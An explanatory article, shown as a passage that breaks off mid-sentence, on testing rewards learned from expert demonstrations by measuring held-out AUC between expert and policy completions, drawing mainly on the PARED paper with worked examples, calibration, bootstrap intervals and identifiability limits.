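# Held-out separation of expert and policy completions as a check on learned rewards

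## What is being checked, and why before the reward is used?

Held-out separation is a test of a learned reward for a language model. The reward is a function that scores answers, fitted so that example answers score higher than the model's own. The test measures whether, and by how much, the examples still score higher on prompts that were not used in the fitting. Researchers usually run it before they use the reward to pick answers or train the model.

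A prompt is the text a language model receives, such as a question or a conversation so far, and a completion is a full answer to it. The policy is the language model whose answers someone wants to improve or choose among. A demonstration, or expert completion, is an example answer that shows the wanted behaviour. The expert can be a person or a stronger language model. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) gives the most detailed worked example, a method named PARED (Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations). The paper's current version differs from the first, dated July 2026, in its features and figures. In the current version, most of the experts are GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, instructed to write for adults or for children.

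### Why fit a reward to demonstrations at all

Demonstrations are ordinarily used for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the policy to reproduce them one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In an example from *InverseRLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024), the prompt asks for the color of the sky and the demonstration reads "The color of the sky is blue". Training raises the probability of "The" after the prompt, then of "color" after "The", and so on. Roboticists call this procedure behaviour cloning. Its known weakness is that the model is trained only to continue the demonstrator's partial answers, while in use it has to continue its own, including any mistakes.

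SFT also changes the model without producing a separate statement of what made the demonstrations good. An explicit reward would provide one, and if it is simple enough, a person can see which properties raise the score. The reward can also be used for best-of-N selection, which samples N completions from the policy and returns the highest-scoring one without changing the model's weights. It can also be used for reinforcement learning, in which the policy writes new completions and training shifts it towards those that score well. This gives the model feedback on its own text, which SFT does not provide. There is some evidence that reinforcement learning on the reward captures something SFT misses. In the current version of PARED, a model trained with SFT on 4,000 demonstrations won 79.0% of non-tied comparisons against the original model. Further training on the learned reward, with the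 same prompts and no further fine-tuning on the demonstrations, raised that to 85.8%. A single language model judged the comparisons, so part of the gain may be due to style.

Most rewards for language models are learned from a different kind of data, in which annotators compare two answers and say which they prefer. Sun and van der Schaar note that these labels are noisy and expensive, and that private data often cannot be sent to outside annotators. A hospital may have years of doctors' written recommendations, and a company may have transcripts of its best support staff, with no comparisons between better and worse answers. They can either use SFT alone or learn a reward from the demonstrations.

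### How rewards came to be learned by classification

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of it. Inverse reinforcement learning, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, tries to infer the reward from observed behaviour. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) found that observations alone don't determine the reward, because many different rewards make the same behaviour optimal. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes all behaviour optimal. They proposed choosing a reward that separates the observed behaviour as far as possible from other, worse behaviour.

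Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into an iterative algorithm. Their example is driving, which most adults can do but few could write down as a formula. They assumed that the driver's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as whether the car has just hit another or is in the middle lane. The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and finds the weights under which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin. It then trains a new policy to maximise that reward, and repeats both steps until the margin is negligible. Abbeel and Ng observed that finding the weights is the same problem a support vector machine solves, with the expert's average features labelled +1 and those of the earlier policies −1, so finding a reward became a classification problem. They guaranteed that a policy matching the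 expert's average features does nearly as well as the expert under the expert's own reward, but not that the algorithm recovers that reward.

In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), Ho and Ermon (2016) put a trained discriminator in this role, a classifier that estimates whether a piece of behaviour came from the expert or from the policy being trained. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes its training data as pairs of a situation and an action, labelled 1 for the expert and 0 for the policy. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) describes a repeating loop in which the policy acts, the discriminator updates on the new behaviour, and the policy trains to earn a higher "expert" probability. Ideally, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes, the discriminator ends up outputting 0.5 for everything because it can't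 distinguish the policy from the expert. GAIL training is therefore meant to eliminate the separation between the two. The check on a learned reward measures the same separation before any policy training, when one hopes it is large.

For a language model, the prompt is the situation, and the whole completion can count as one action. Sun and van der Schaar write the objective this way, as do Wiliński and colleagues, but the two groups differ on which texts should serve as positive examples and what input the discriminator may use.

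### The objective, with one prompt worked through

PARED first reduces each completion, together with its prompt, to a short list of numbers, its features. Write $\tau$ for a prompt and completion, $\phi(\tau)$ for the features, $\mu$ for the demonstrations and $\pi$ for the policy. The discriminator $D$ returns a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the completion is a demonstration. Fitting means choosing $D$ to maximise

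$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu}[\log D(\phi(\tau))] + \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[\log(1-D(\phi(\tau)))]$$

and the reward is then $r(\tau)=\log D(\phi(\tau))$. The first term grows when demonstrations get high probabilities, the second when policy completions get low ones.

Suppose the prompt is "Why do leaves change colour in autumn?" and, for simplicity, there are only two features: a helpfulness score from 0 to 1, and length in tokens divided by 2,048. (The current version of PARED uses eight features, along with their squares and products: helpfulness, harmlessness, five topic proportions and length.) Suppose also that fitting on many prompts has produced the rule "6 × helpfulness + 2 × length − 5" (the numbers are invented), whose result the logistic function converts into a probability.

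| Completion | Helpfulness | Length | D | r = log D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.71 | −0.34 |
| Policy answer A | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.38 | −0.97 |
| Policy answer B | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.55 | −0.60 |
| Policy answer C | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.91 |

The demonstration and answer A together contribute log 0.71 + log 0.62, or about −0.82, to the objective. A discriminator that answered 0.5 both times would get −1.39, so the fitted rule does better than guessing. Best-of-N with N = 3 selects answer B, which is also the most helpful of the policy's three answers. But the reward ranks answer C above answer A, even though C is less helpful, because C is long. The objective allows this because any feature that helps to distinguish demonstrations from the policy's answers earns reward, and length is such a feature if demonstrations tend to be longer.

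With unlimited data and an unrestricted discriminator, the best possible $D$ at any point in feature space is the density of demonstrations there divided by the combined density of demonstrations and policy completions. A high reward therefore means that demonstrations are common at that point relative to policy completions. Quality affects the reward only through the choice of demonstrator.

Other authors turn $D$ into a reward differently. The original GAIL reward is $-\log(1-D)$, and Sun and van der Schaar use $\log D-\log(1-D)$. (*Deep Reinforcement Learning* swaps the labels, so its $-\log D$ equals GAIL's reward.) All of these rise with $D$, so they rank any set of completions in the same order and give the same result in best-of-N and in any separation measure that depends only on order. The choice can matter in reinforcement learning because the gaps between scores differ. Raising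 $D$ from 0.90 to 0.99 adds about 0.1 to $\log D$ and 2.3 to $-\log(1-D)$.

### The check, and the case for running it first

In the first version of the PARED paper, Wiliński and colleagues ask whether the score distinguishes expert from policy completions on held-out prompts before any downstream use. Held-out prompts are those used neither to fit the reward nor to train the policy. In the example above, one would freeze the weights 6, 2 and −5, take a new question about, say, the tides, and compute $r$ for an expert answer and a policy answer. The usual summary over many held-out prompts is the AUC, the probability that a random expert completion scores higher than a random policy completion, where 0.5 is chance.

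The prompts have to be new because a flexible enough classifier can separate the texts it was fitted on by memorising them. A rule with two weights can memorise very little, but a neural network reading raw text could separate its training pairs perfectly without learning anything that applies to new prompts. Best-of-N and further training both require scores for completions the discriminator has never seen, so a reward that works only on its fitting data is useless for either.

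The check also requires little work compared with the training run that follows, which takes 1,250 optimisation steps in the current version of PARED, with the policy generating new completions throughout. Nobody has to label the completions, because whoever assembled the data already knows which came from the expert and which from the policy. The check involves no policy training. It needs only some held-out demonstrations, a batch of policy samples on the same prompts, and a pass to compute the features (in PARED, another language model scores helpfulness and harmlessness).

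Checking the reward first also makes faults easier to diagnose, which may be the better reason to do it. When a trained policy turns out badly, the fault could lie in the reward, the optimiser settings, the starting model, or over-optimisation, where the learned reward keeps rising while the quality it stands for stalls or falls. Telling these apart afterwards takes more training runs. If the reward fails on new prompts before it is used, the fault can be traced to the reward, because no policy has yet been trained on it.

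### How this differs from accuracy on preference pairs

A similar-looking number is used to evaluate the reward models behind most chat assistants. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard way to train them. Each training item is a prompt with two completions, one chosen and one rejected. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that the chosen one wins is $\sigma(r_c-r_r)$, the logistic function of the difference between their scores. The natural test of such a reward model is accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the chosen completion gets the higher score.

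The two tests differ in what the label means. In a preference pair, a person has read both answers and picked one. Both answers may come from the same model, in which case, as Sun and van der Schaar point out, the reward cannot rely on a difference of origin. If the pair is answers A and B above, the reward is scored only on whether it agrees with the reader about which is better. In the separation check, one text comes from the expert and the other from the policy, and the label records only which is which. A reward could pass this check by detecting a phrase the expert often uses, and then have no basis for choosing between A and B, neither of which contains it. An AUC of 0.83 and a preference accuracy of 83% are therefore not comparable, even though both are the share of pairs ranked correctly.

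One cannot tell from the loss function which kind of reward one has. Wiliński and colleagues point out that a Bradley–Terry objective can also be used on expert–policy pairs, with the demonstration labelled "chosen" and the policy's answer "rejected". If the score is flexible enough, the optimum ranks the answers to a prompt by how much more likely the expert is to write them than the policy is. The software then reports an accuracy on "preferences", even though nobody has compared the two answers.

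## How is held-out separation measured?

Researchers take a set of prompts that the expert has already answered, have the policy answer them too, and split the prompts into two parts. They fit the discriminator on the answers to one part and use it to score the answers to the other. They then summarise how far the scores separate expert answers from policy answers, usually as an AUC with an interval around it.

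### Splitting by prompt

All the answers to a prompt have to go on the same side of the split between fitting and test data. Each prompt has at least one expert answer and one policy answer, and in PARED it has more, because the data include separate answers for adults and for children. Shuffling individual answers could put GPT-5.1's adult answer to a question about kitchen knives in the fitting data and its child answer in the test data. The two probably share vocabulary and advice, so a flexible discriminator could recognise the second from having seen the first. The test score would then partly reflect memory of particular questions.

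Leakage of this kind usually inflates the score, but it can also lower it. Suppose each prompt has one expert answer and one policy answer, and the expert's is in the fitting data while the policy's is in the test data. A discriminator that has learned to associate the prompt's subject with the expert will then misclassify the policy's answer. In either case, the score no longer estimates how the reward performs on new prompts.

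Splitting the data by prompt does not prevent every leak. A dataset may contain the same prompt twice with trivial differences. In an experiment on UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts and rated answers, Wiliński and colleagues therefore ignore differences in spacing and remove any prompt that occurs on both sides of the split, though this does not catch reworded prompts. Features can also leak information if their definition depends on the data. PARED's topic features come from a statistical model of which words occur together, so for the separation test the researchers fit that model only on the training completions, then apply it unchanged to the held-out ones.

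Only the prompts change across the split. The expert, its instructions, the policy and the source of the prompts stay the same. In PARED's main test, that source is HH-RLHF, a set of conversations released by the AI company Anthropic. A good score therefore applies to new prompts of the same kind, answered by the same two models. The score can be very different with another policy. In PARED's current version, discriminators fitted against Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small off-the-shelf model, had a held-out AUC of 0.831, averaged over the two audiences. Newly fitted discriminators reached only 0.522, barely above chance, against the same model after SFT on the demonstrations.

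### Generating completions and computing features

The policy should answer the prompts with the same settings it will have in later use, because the discriminator learns whatever differences the settings create. When Wiliński and colleagues sampled best-of-N candidates from GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, they told it to write one or two short paragraphs or a few bullet points. They told the expert to use its usual level of verbosity, so part of any difference in length between the two comes from the instructions.

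In the current version of PARED, Wiliński and colleagues compute the eight features as follows:

- **Helpfulness and harmlessness.** Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, gives each completion two scores from 1 to 10, which the researchers divide by 10. The scoring instructions treat refusals in opposite ways. A refusal to explain how to kidnap someone should get 1 or 2 for helpfulness and 9 or 10 for harmlessness.
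- **Topics.** Latent Dirichlet allocation, a method for finding groups of words that tend to occur together, describes each completion as a mixture of five topics. The five proportions add up to one. The method's input is a count of words that gives more weight to those that are rare in the collection.
- **Length.** Since the divisor is 2,048 tokens, a longer expert answer gets a value above 1.

The discriminator is a logistic regression on 44 inputs, including the squares and products of the features. The products let the effect of one feature depend on another, so harmlessness, for example, can count for more in one topic than in the rest. A penalty on large weights makes the discriminator less likely to rely on oddities of the fitting data. The researchers fit one discriminator for adults and another for children, adjusting only the 44 weights and a constant in each.

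### From scores to AUC

The discriminator then scores every held-out completion. With $r_E$ for the score of a random expert completion and $r_P$ for that of a random policy completion, and ties counted as half, the AUC is

$$\mathrm{AUC}=\Pr(r_E>r_P)+\tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(r_E=r_P).$$

The AUC estimate compares every expert completion with every policy completion, so 400 of each give 160,000 comparisons, most of them between answers to different prompts. Within-prompt pair accuracy uses only the 400 comparisons in which both completions answer the same prompt. Both measures count a tie as half.

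The two measures can disagree even on very simple data:

| | Expert's score | Policy's score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Prompt B | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The expert completion scores higher on both prompts, so pair accuracy is 100%. The AUC compares each expert score with every policy score, including those from the other prompt. The expert's 0.9 is higher than both 0.7 and 0.3, and its 0.5 is higher than 0.3 but lower than 0.7. The expert score is higher in three of the four comparisons, so the AUC is 0.75.

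The AUC is lower because prompt A gets high scores whichever model answers it. Prompt A might be a homework question that both models answer in full, and prompt B a request that both decline, which gives both answers a low helpfulness score. Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt can change the AUC but not the pair accuracy. The AUC can also be higher than the pair accuracy. If the expert scores 0.6 against the policy's 0.7 on one prompt and 0.9 against 0.1 on another, the AUC is 0.75 and the pair accuracy is 50%.

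Pair accuracy is the more relevant measure for best-of-N, because best-of-N only compares answers to the same prompt, though all of those answers come from the policy. Pair accuracy is also more relevant for GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used in PARED, because it rates each completion relative to others for the same prompt. AUC suits uses that compare scores across prompts, such as deleting every completion in a dataset that scores below a fixed threshold. One can also compute AUC when the expert and the policy have answered different prompts, but then a difference between the prompts can look like a difference between the answers.

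### What PARED reports

In the current version, the expert is GPT-5.1 and the policy is GPT-OSS-20B. The 8,000 completions are split 80/20 by prompt. That total is consistent with 2,000 prompts, each with an expert and a policy answer for each audience, which would leave 400 prompts and 1,600 completions for the test.

| Held-out completions | Discriminator | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | Adult | 0.833 |
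| Child | Child | 0.910 |
| Both, pooled | One per audience | 0.875 |
| Both, pooled | A single one, not told the audience | 0.873 |

The answers for children are easier to tell apart, probably because the expert, GPT-5.1, was instructed to refuse anything even slightly controversial and refer the child to a trusted adult. The extra refusals directly affect the helpfulness and harmlessness scores.

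The pooled 0.875 includes comparisons across the two audiences, so it is not an average of the two figures above it. If the groups are equal in size, half of the comparisons pair an expert answer for one audience with a policy answer for the other, and the expert answer must score higher in about 88% of those pairs to produce the pooled figure. These pairs have little bearing on either intended use, because no one has to choose between an answer for an adult and an answer for a child to different questions, so the separate figures are more informative.

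The first version of the paper, which used seven features and left out length, reported slightly lower pooled AUCs of 0.849 with a discriminator for each audience and 0.848 with a single one. This suggests that one set of weights works almost as well as two. Wiliński and colleagues took the similar figures as a sign that the audience label was not the only source of the signal, but the label could hardly separate expert from policy by itself, since both wrote answers for each audience. The comparison does not rule out that the discriminators respond to which model wrote a text, and in the same version the AUC fell to 0.616 when GPT-5.1 wrote both the expert and policy answers.

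### The interval

An AUC measured on a few hundred prompts would differ on another few hundred. Wiliński and colleagues estimate this variation with a bootstrap, which imitates new test sets by resampling the existing one. They resample expert and policy predictions separately, with replacement, keeping each group the same size, and recompute the AUC each of 1,000 times. With 400 completions on each side, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about ±0.03 around 0.833 and ±0.02 around 0.910. The gap between the two audiences is therefore too large to be explained by which completions were in the test.

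The discriminators stay fixed throughout the bootstrap, so the interval leaves out variation from earlier steps. Fitting on a different set of prompts would give different weights and perhaps different topics, and sampling the policy again would give different answers. Including this variation would require repeating the whole procedure with new splits and new samples. Most of the computation would go to generating and scoring the new answers, since fitting takes little.

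Wiliński and colleagues also do not mention resampling by prompt, which would keep all the answers to a prompt together in each draw. Answers to the same prompt tend to have similar scores, so they are not independent, and treating them as if they were can make the interval too wide or too narrow. Within one audience, a prompt that raises the expert's score often raises the policy's too. The two changes partly cancel in the AUC, so ignoring this shared effect makes the interval too wide. In the pooled data, the expert's adult and child answers to a prompt may both be unusually easy or unusually hard to recognise, and treating them as separate evidence makes the interval too narrow. Drawing whole prompts instead of single completions would deal with both problems.

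### Calibration

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. A discriminator that gives every expert completion 0.51 and every policy completion 0.49 has an AUC of 1, and so does one that gives them 0.99 and 0.01. A calibration curve shows whether the predicted probabilities are accurate. The held-out completions are grouped by predicted probability, and the curve plots the share of each group that the expert wrote. If the expert wrote 80% of the completions with predictions near 0.8, the discriminator is well calibrated at that point; if the expert wrote only 65%, it is overconfident. Wiliński and colleagues plot these curves for each audience and for the pooled predictions.

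Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so it does not need calibrated probabilities, but reinforcement learning is sensitive to the gaps between scores. Both discriminators above have a perfect AUC, yet with the reward $\log D$, expert and policy completions differ by 0.04 under the first and by 4.6 under the second.

A calibration curve also depends on the share of expert completions in the test set. When that share is half, a calibrated prediction of 0.8 means that the expert wrote 80% of the completions given that prediction. With nine policy completions for every expert one, the expert would have written only about 31% of the completions with that prediction. The AUC would not change, since it is calculated from pairs of one expert completion and one policy completion.

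### Why separation on the fitting data is not enough

Two rewards can fit the same data perfectly and then behave quite differently on new data. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, show this for two common kinds of reward model. They trained both on the same preference pairs, with the same loss and from the same starting language models. An explicit reward model takes the language model's internal representation of the prompt and answer, a long list of numbers, and converts it into a score with one added layer. An implicit reward model has no such layer. Its score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is

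$$\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

which measures how much more probable the answer has become under the trained model $\pi$ than under the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, multiplied by a constant $\beta$.

Razin and colleagues prove their result for a simplified case in which every training answer is a single token and the internal representations stay fixed. Both kinds of model learn to rank all the training pairs correctly. But training an implicit model changes only the output weights of tokens that appeared as training answers. For two tokens that never appeared, the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change, so their rewards tie and accuracy on such pairs stays at exactly 0.5 however long training continues. An explicit model can rank the same pairs correctly if the representations of the new answers fall on the right side of the boundary it learned from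 the old ones.

They also tested answers of ordinary length. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the researchers wrote four chosen answers that agreed and four rejected answers that disagreed. Both kinds of reward model scored 100% on the training prompts and on new prompts. When the researchers reworded the answers, the explicit models still scored 100%, but the implicit models scored about 2%, ranking almost every pair the wrong way round. The new prompts hadn't revealed this problem because they used the same answers as in training.

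This matters for the separation check because expert completions repeat the same statements. PARED's child expert, for example, has instructions to say that it is keeping the child safe whenever it refuses. Such statements will appear in both the training and held-out sets however the prompts are split, and a discriminator that takes raw text as input could rely on them.

On larger datasets, Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model from six language models and measured average accuracy on several sorts of test pair:

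| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | Held-out, same dataset | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| | Same prompts, answers reworded or translated | 0.665 | 0.602 |
| | Maths and code | 0.621 | 0.720 |
| RewardMATH (maths) | Held-out, same dataset | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| | Maths from another dataset | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| | Chat and code | 0.505 | 0.517 |

After training on RewardMATH, the two kinds of reward model were indistinguishable on held-out pairs from the same dataset. On maths from another dataset, the implicit models were close to guessing, while the other kind was almost always right. Neither kind was better everywhere, since the implicit models did better on maths and code after training on chat. A held-out test can catch a reward that has only memorised its fitting data, but it may miss one that relies on wording shared by the fitting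 and test data.

These are accuracies on preference pairs, not expert–policy AUCs, and PARED is less able to memorise its fitting data. Each discriminator learns 44 weights from about 3,200 completions, if the groups are equal in size, and does not take the text directly as input. So its AUC on the fitting data is probably close to its held-out AUC.

### Held-out accuracy for rewards written as code

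A reward can also be a short computer program. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026) have a language model write Python functions that should score expert behaviour above other behaviour. The model then revises the code using examples that a function scored badly. The method keeps the best functions and repeats the process, needing fewer than 100 rounds when one function has to cover many tasks. The data are trajectories, which record the actions in complete attempts at a task in a simulated world or on a phone.

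For each of 20 levels of BabyAI, a set of simple tasks in a grid of rooms, Sapora and colleagues collected about 500 trajectories from a program that solves the level optimally and 500 from an untrained agent. They trained on at most 16 trajectories and tested on the rest, according to the version of their paper published at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. The test set is about 98% of the data, compared with a fifth for PARED, so a perfect result is unlikely to be due to a lucky test set. With eight expert trajectories for training, test accuracy reached 1.0 on every level.

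A value of 1.0 means that the function scores every expert state above every negative one, which corresponds to an AUC of 1. Sapora and colleagues sometimes call this number "fitness", but their fitness formula sums log probabilities and can never exceed zero. The 1.0 must therefore come from a separate measure of accuracy, so intermediate values, such as the 0.95 they report with a single negative trajectory, can't be read as AUCs.

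The perfect scores are also partly due to easy comparisons. In BabyAI, only the last state of an expert trajectory counts as a positive example, and in that state the task is complete. An agent acting at random seldom completes the task, so a function that checks for completion will separate the two. It will also be the right reward, because BabyAI tasks have a definite goal. The phone experiment is less convincing. Its expert trajectories show people using the timer and stopwatch in the Clock app, and its negative ones come from other apps, such as Calculator, so a function could do well by checking which app is open. The test set also has few expert trajectories, because an 80/20 split of 28 leaves only five or six. Even a function that failed on nearly 40% of such trajectories would have about a one in twenty chance of getting six out of six right.

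Accurate rewards did not always train good agents. On a BabyAI level that requires opening two doors, an agent trained with a correct reward got stuck partway. It learned the task only after the language model rewrote the reward function so that the score rose steadily along the expert's trajectories.

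## What does the score establish about a reward, and what can it not establish?

A held-out AUC reliably above 0.5 shows that expert and policy completions differ in the features the discriminator uses, and that the reward detects this difference on new prompts. It does not show that the difference is related to quality, or that the reward is a good one to maximise. An AUC near 0.5 is harder to interpret because it can have several causes.

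### A test of whether two samples differ

Statisticians use a two-sample test to decide whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes a version that labels the first sample 0 and the second 1, shuffles them together, trains a classifier on part of the data and measures its accuracy on the rest. If both samples come from the same distribution, the labels are arbitrary and the accuracy should stay near 50%. Accuracy clearly above 50% is evidence that the distributions differ. The check on a learned reward follows the same steps, except that it uses AUC instead of accuracy and splits the data by prompt.

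If the expert and the policy wrote indistinguishable answers, an AUC computed from 400 completions of each would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.02, treating the completions as independent. It would exceed about 0.53 less than 5% of the time. Wiliński and colleagues report an AUC of 0.833 for adults in the current version of PARED, about sixteen standard deviations above 0.5, so the expert and policy completions almost certainly differ.

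This is a weak test, though, because statistical significance depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the difference. With 40,000 completions on each side, an AUC of 0.504 would also pass, but a reward that ranks 50.4% of pairs correctly is of little use.

The test is also symmetric, so it can't show which set of completions is better. Suppose a company means to use transcripts of its best support staff as demonstrations but loads the worst ones by mistake. The discriminator may separate them from the policy's answers just as well, giving the same AUC, and the score would not reveal that the resulting reward favours bad support. Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest inspecting the classifier to see how two samples differ, since its weights show which features matter and its individual predictions show which examples are easy to tell apart. PARED suits this because it has only 44 weights,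 all on named features or their products. But someone still has to decide whether the features with large weights are worth rewarding.

### What the ideal discriminator measures

The formula for the ideal discriminator follows directly from the fitting objective. Take one point $z$ in feature space, and let $q_\mu(z)$ and $q_\pi(z)$ be the densities of demonstrations and policy completions there. The point contributes

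$$q_\mu(z)\log D(z)+q_\pi(z)\log(1-D(z))$$

to the objective. An unrestricted discriminator can choose $D(z)$ separately at every point, so one can set the derivative to zero at each:

$$\frac{q_\mu(z)}{D(z)}=\frac{q_\pi(z)}{1-D(z)},\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad D^\star(z)=\frac{q_\mu(z)}{q_\mu(z)+q_\pi(z)}.$$

The odds, $D^\star/(1-D^\star)$, are then the density ratio $q_\mu/q_\pi$. Where demonstrations are three times as common as policy completions, $D^\star$ is 0.75.

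This assumes equal weight on the two sets. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) notes that if the sets differ in size, the density ratio still equals the odds multiplied by a known constant. With nine policy completions for every demonstration, the same point would get odds of 3/9 and a $D$ of 0.25. Every other point's odds would fall by the same factor, so the order of the scores would not change.

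No score based on the same features can have a higher AUC than the density ratio. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) uses the same fact to identify the likelihood ratio as the best possible detector of machine-written text. So improving a discriminator's AUC on given features brings its ranking closer to the density ratio's. The density ratio reflects how typical an answer is of the expert, not how good it is.

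The two can come apart even when the only feature is quality itself. Suppose the expert's helpfulness scores are roughly normal with mean 0.80 and standard deviation 0.05, while the policy's have mean 0.70 and standard deviation 0.10. (These numbers are invented.) The expert is better on average and more consistent. The ideal discriminator then gives:

| Helpfulness of the answer | Density ratio | D |
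|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| 0.80 | 3.30 | 0.77 |
| 0.90 | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

A perfect answer gets the lowest score in the table. It is four of the expert's standard deviations above the expert's mean but only three of the policy's above the policy's mean, so the erratic policy produces such answers more often than the steady expert. The ideal discriminator has an AUC of about 0.83 here, while ranking answers by helpfulness gives about 0.81. Picking the reward with the higher AUC would therefore pick the one that scores a mediocre answer above a perfect one. PARED could learn such a reward, because the logarithm of the ratio of two normal densities is a quadratic function and PARED's discriminator includes squared features.

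### How large a difference a score implies

An AUC also says something about how far apart the two distributions are. The usual measure is total variation distance (TV), the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) proves that every detector satisfies

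$$\mathrm{AUC}\le\frac12+\mathrm{TV}-\frac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}.$$

The theorem concerns human and machine-written text, but it holds for any two distributions, including those of expert and policy completions.

The argument is short. Pick a threshold, and let $x$ be the share of policy completions that score above it and $y$ the share of expert completions that do. "Scores above the threshold" describes one set of completions, so $y-x$ cannot exceed TV. Nor can $y$ exceed 1. As the threshold falls, the point $(x,y)$ traces a curve from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the area under that curve is the AUC. The curve has to stay below the line $y=x+\mathrm{TV}$, which cuts off a triangle in the top left corner of the unit square. The triangle's two short sides both have length $1-\mathrm{TV}$, so

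$$\mathrm{AUC}\le 1-\frac{(1-\mathrm{TV})^2}{2},$$

which is the same bound with the terms rearranged.

If PARED's pooled AUC in the current version, 0.875, were the exact value for an unlimited number of prompts, the triangle would have an area of at most 0.125. Its sides would then be at most 0.5, so TV would be at least 0.5. This means the expert's completions would fall into some set of answers at least 50 percentage points more often than the policy's. The same calculation gives a TV of at least 0.42 for adults (AUC 0.833) and at least 0.58 for children (AUC 0.910). The true TVs may be higher. For example, if the scores of the expert's and the policy's completions were normal with equal variances, an AUC of 0.875 would correspond to a TV of 0.58.

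The result also applies to the texts themselves, because any set of feature values corresponds to a set of texts, but it does not identify that set. Suppose half of the expert's answers open with a stock phrase the policy never uses, half of the policy's answers end with one the expert never uses, and the answers are otherwise identical. A reward that only favours the first phrase and penalises the second ranks a pair correctly when at least one phrase is present, which is 75% of the time, and ties on the rest. Its AUC is 0.75 + 0.125 = 0.875, exactly the bound for a TV of 0.5, even though the answers are equally good. PARED's features would not detect a stock phrase directly, and experiments would be needed to show whether learned rewards rely on such cues in practice.

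The bound also implies that if a policy comes so close to its expert that TV falls below 0.2, no discriminator can reach an AUC of 0.7, however much data or computing power it has. This condition is hard to check. A measured AUC gives a minimum for TV but no maximum, and *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* points out that estimating the true TV between distributions of text from a limited number of samples is extremely difficult.

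### Different rewards with the same score

Many rewards can pass the check equally well and still disagree about what the policy should do. Here is a small invented set in which the expert's answers are both longer and more helpful:

| Completion | Helpfulness | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, prompt 1 | 0.9 | 400 |
| Expert, prompt 2 | 0.8 | 350 |
| Policy, prompt 1 | 0.6 | 150 |
| Policy, prompt 2 | 0.5 | 200 |

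A reward equal to helpfulness scores both expert answers above both policy answers, so its AUC is 1. A reward equal to length also has an AUC of 1, as does any sum of the two with positive weights. Suppose the policy writes two answers to a third prompt, one with a helpfulness of 0.85 in 120 tokens and the other with 0.4 in 900 tokens. The helpfulness reward ranks the short answer higher, while the length reward ranks the long one higher. Reinforcement learning would widen this difference, because a policy trained on length is rewarded for writing until it reaches the token limit.

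More held-out prompts would not help as long as the two properties occur together. The data would have to include cases where only one is present, such as a short, helpful expert answer paired with a long, useless policy answer.

This is a form of the ambiguity that Ng and Russell called degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) stress in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that it remains even with perfect information about optimal behaviour, so more data would not remove it. The separation check does at least exclude a reward that is zero everywhere, because that reward ties on every pair and gets an AUC of 0.5.

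Ambiguity of this kind isn't always harmful. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) consider all the rewards that a source of data cannot distinguish, even in unlimited quantity. If these rewards all lead to the same result in the intended use, it doesn't matter which one the algorithm learns. They prove that when an optimal demonstrator sometimes takes each of the optimal actions, the demonstrations leave the reward uncertain only in ways that don't affect which policies are optimal in that environment, so any of the remaining rewards can be used to compute an optimal policy there.

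The length reward shows why this result does not carry over to held-out separation. The theorem concerns rewards under which the expert is optimal, while the check requires only that the expert outscore one particular policy. Under the length reward, the expert beats the policy but is far from optimal, since a 900-token answer would score higher than anything the expert wrote. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm was designed to catch this. It trains a new policy on each reward and then requires the next reward to place the expert above that policy too, which a check run once before any policy training does not do.

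Best-of-N can also depend on how a reward ranks suboptimal answers, whereas an optimal policy depends only on which answers the reward ranks highest. When a whole answer counts as one action, an optimal demonstrator shows which answers to a prompt are best, but not how the rest should be ranked. Two rewards could therefore agree on the best answers but rank answers A, B and C from the leaf-colour example in opposite orders. If none of the policy's samples is among the best possible answers, best-of-N has to choose between answers that the demonstrations don't rank.

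A stronger assumption about the expert would settle more. Skalse and colleagues also consider a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, who takes better actions more often, according to a fixed exponential rule. For single answers, this means that the expert writes answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with a probability proportional to $\exp(\beta r(x,y))$, where $\beta$ sets how strongly it favours better answers. The expert's probabilities then determine the reward up to a constant for each prompt. A discriminator does not recover it even so. With the full text as input, its ideal log odds are

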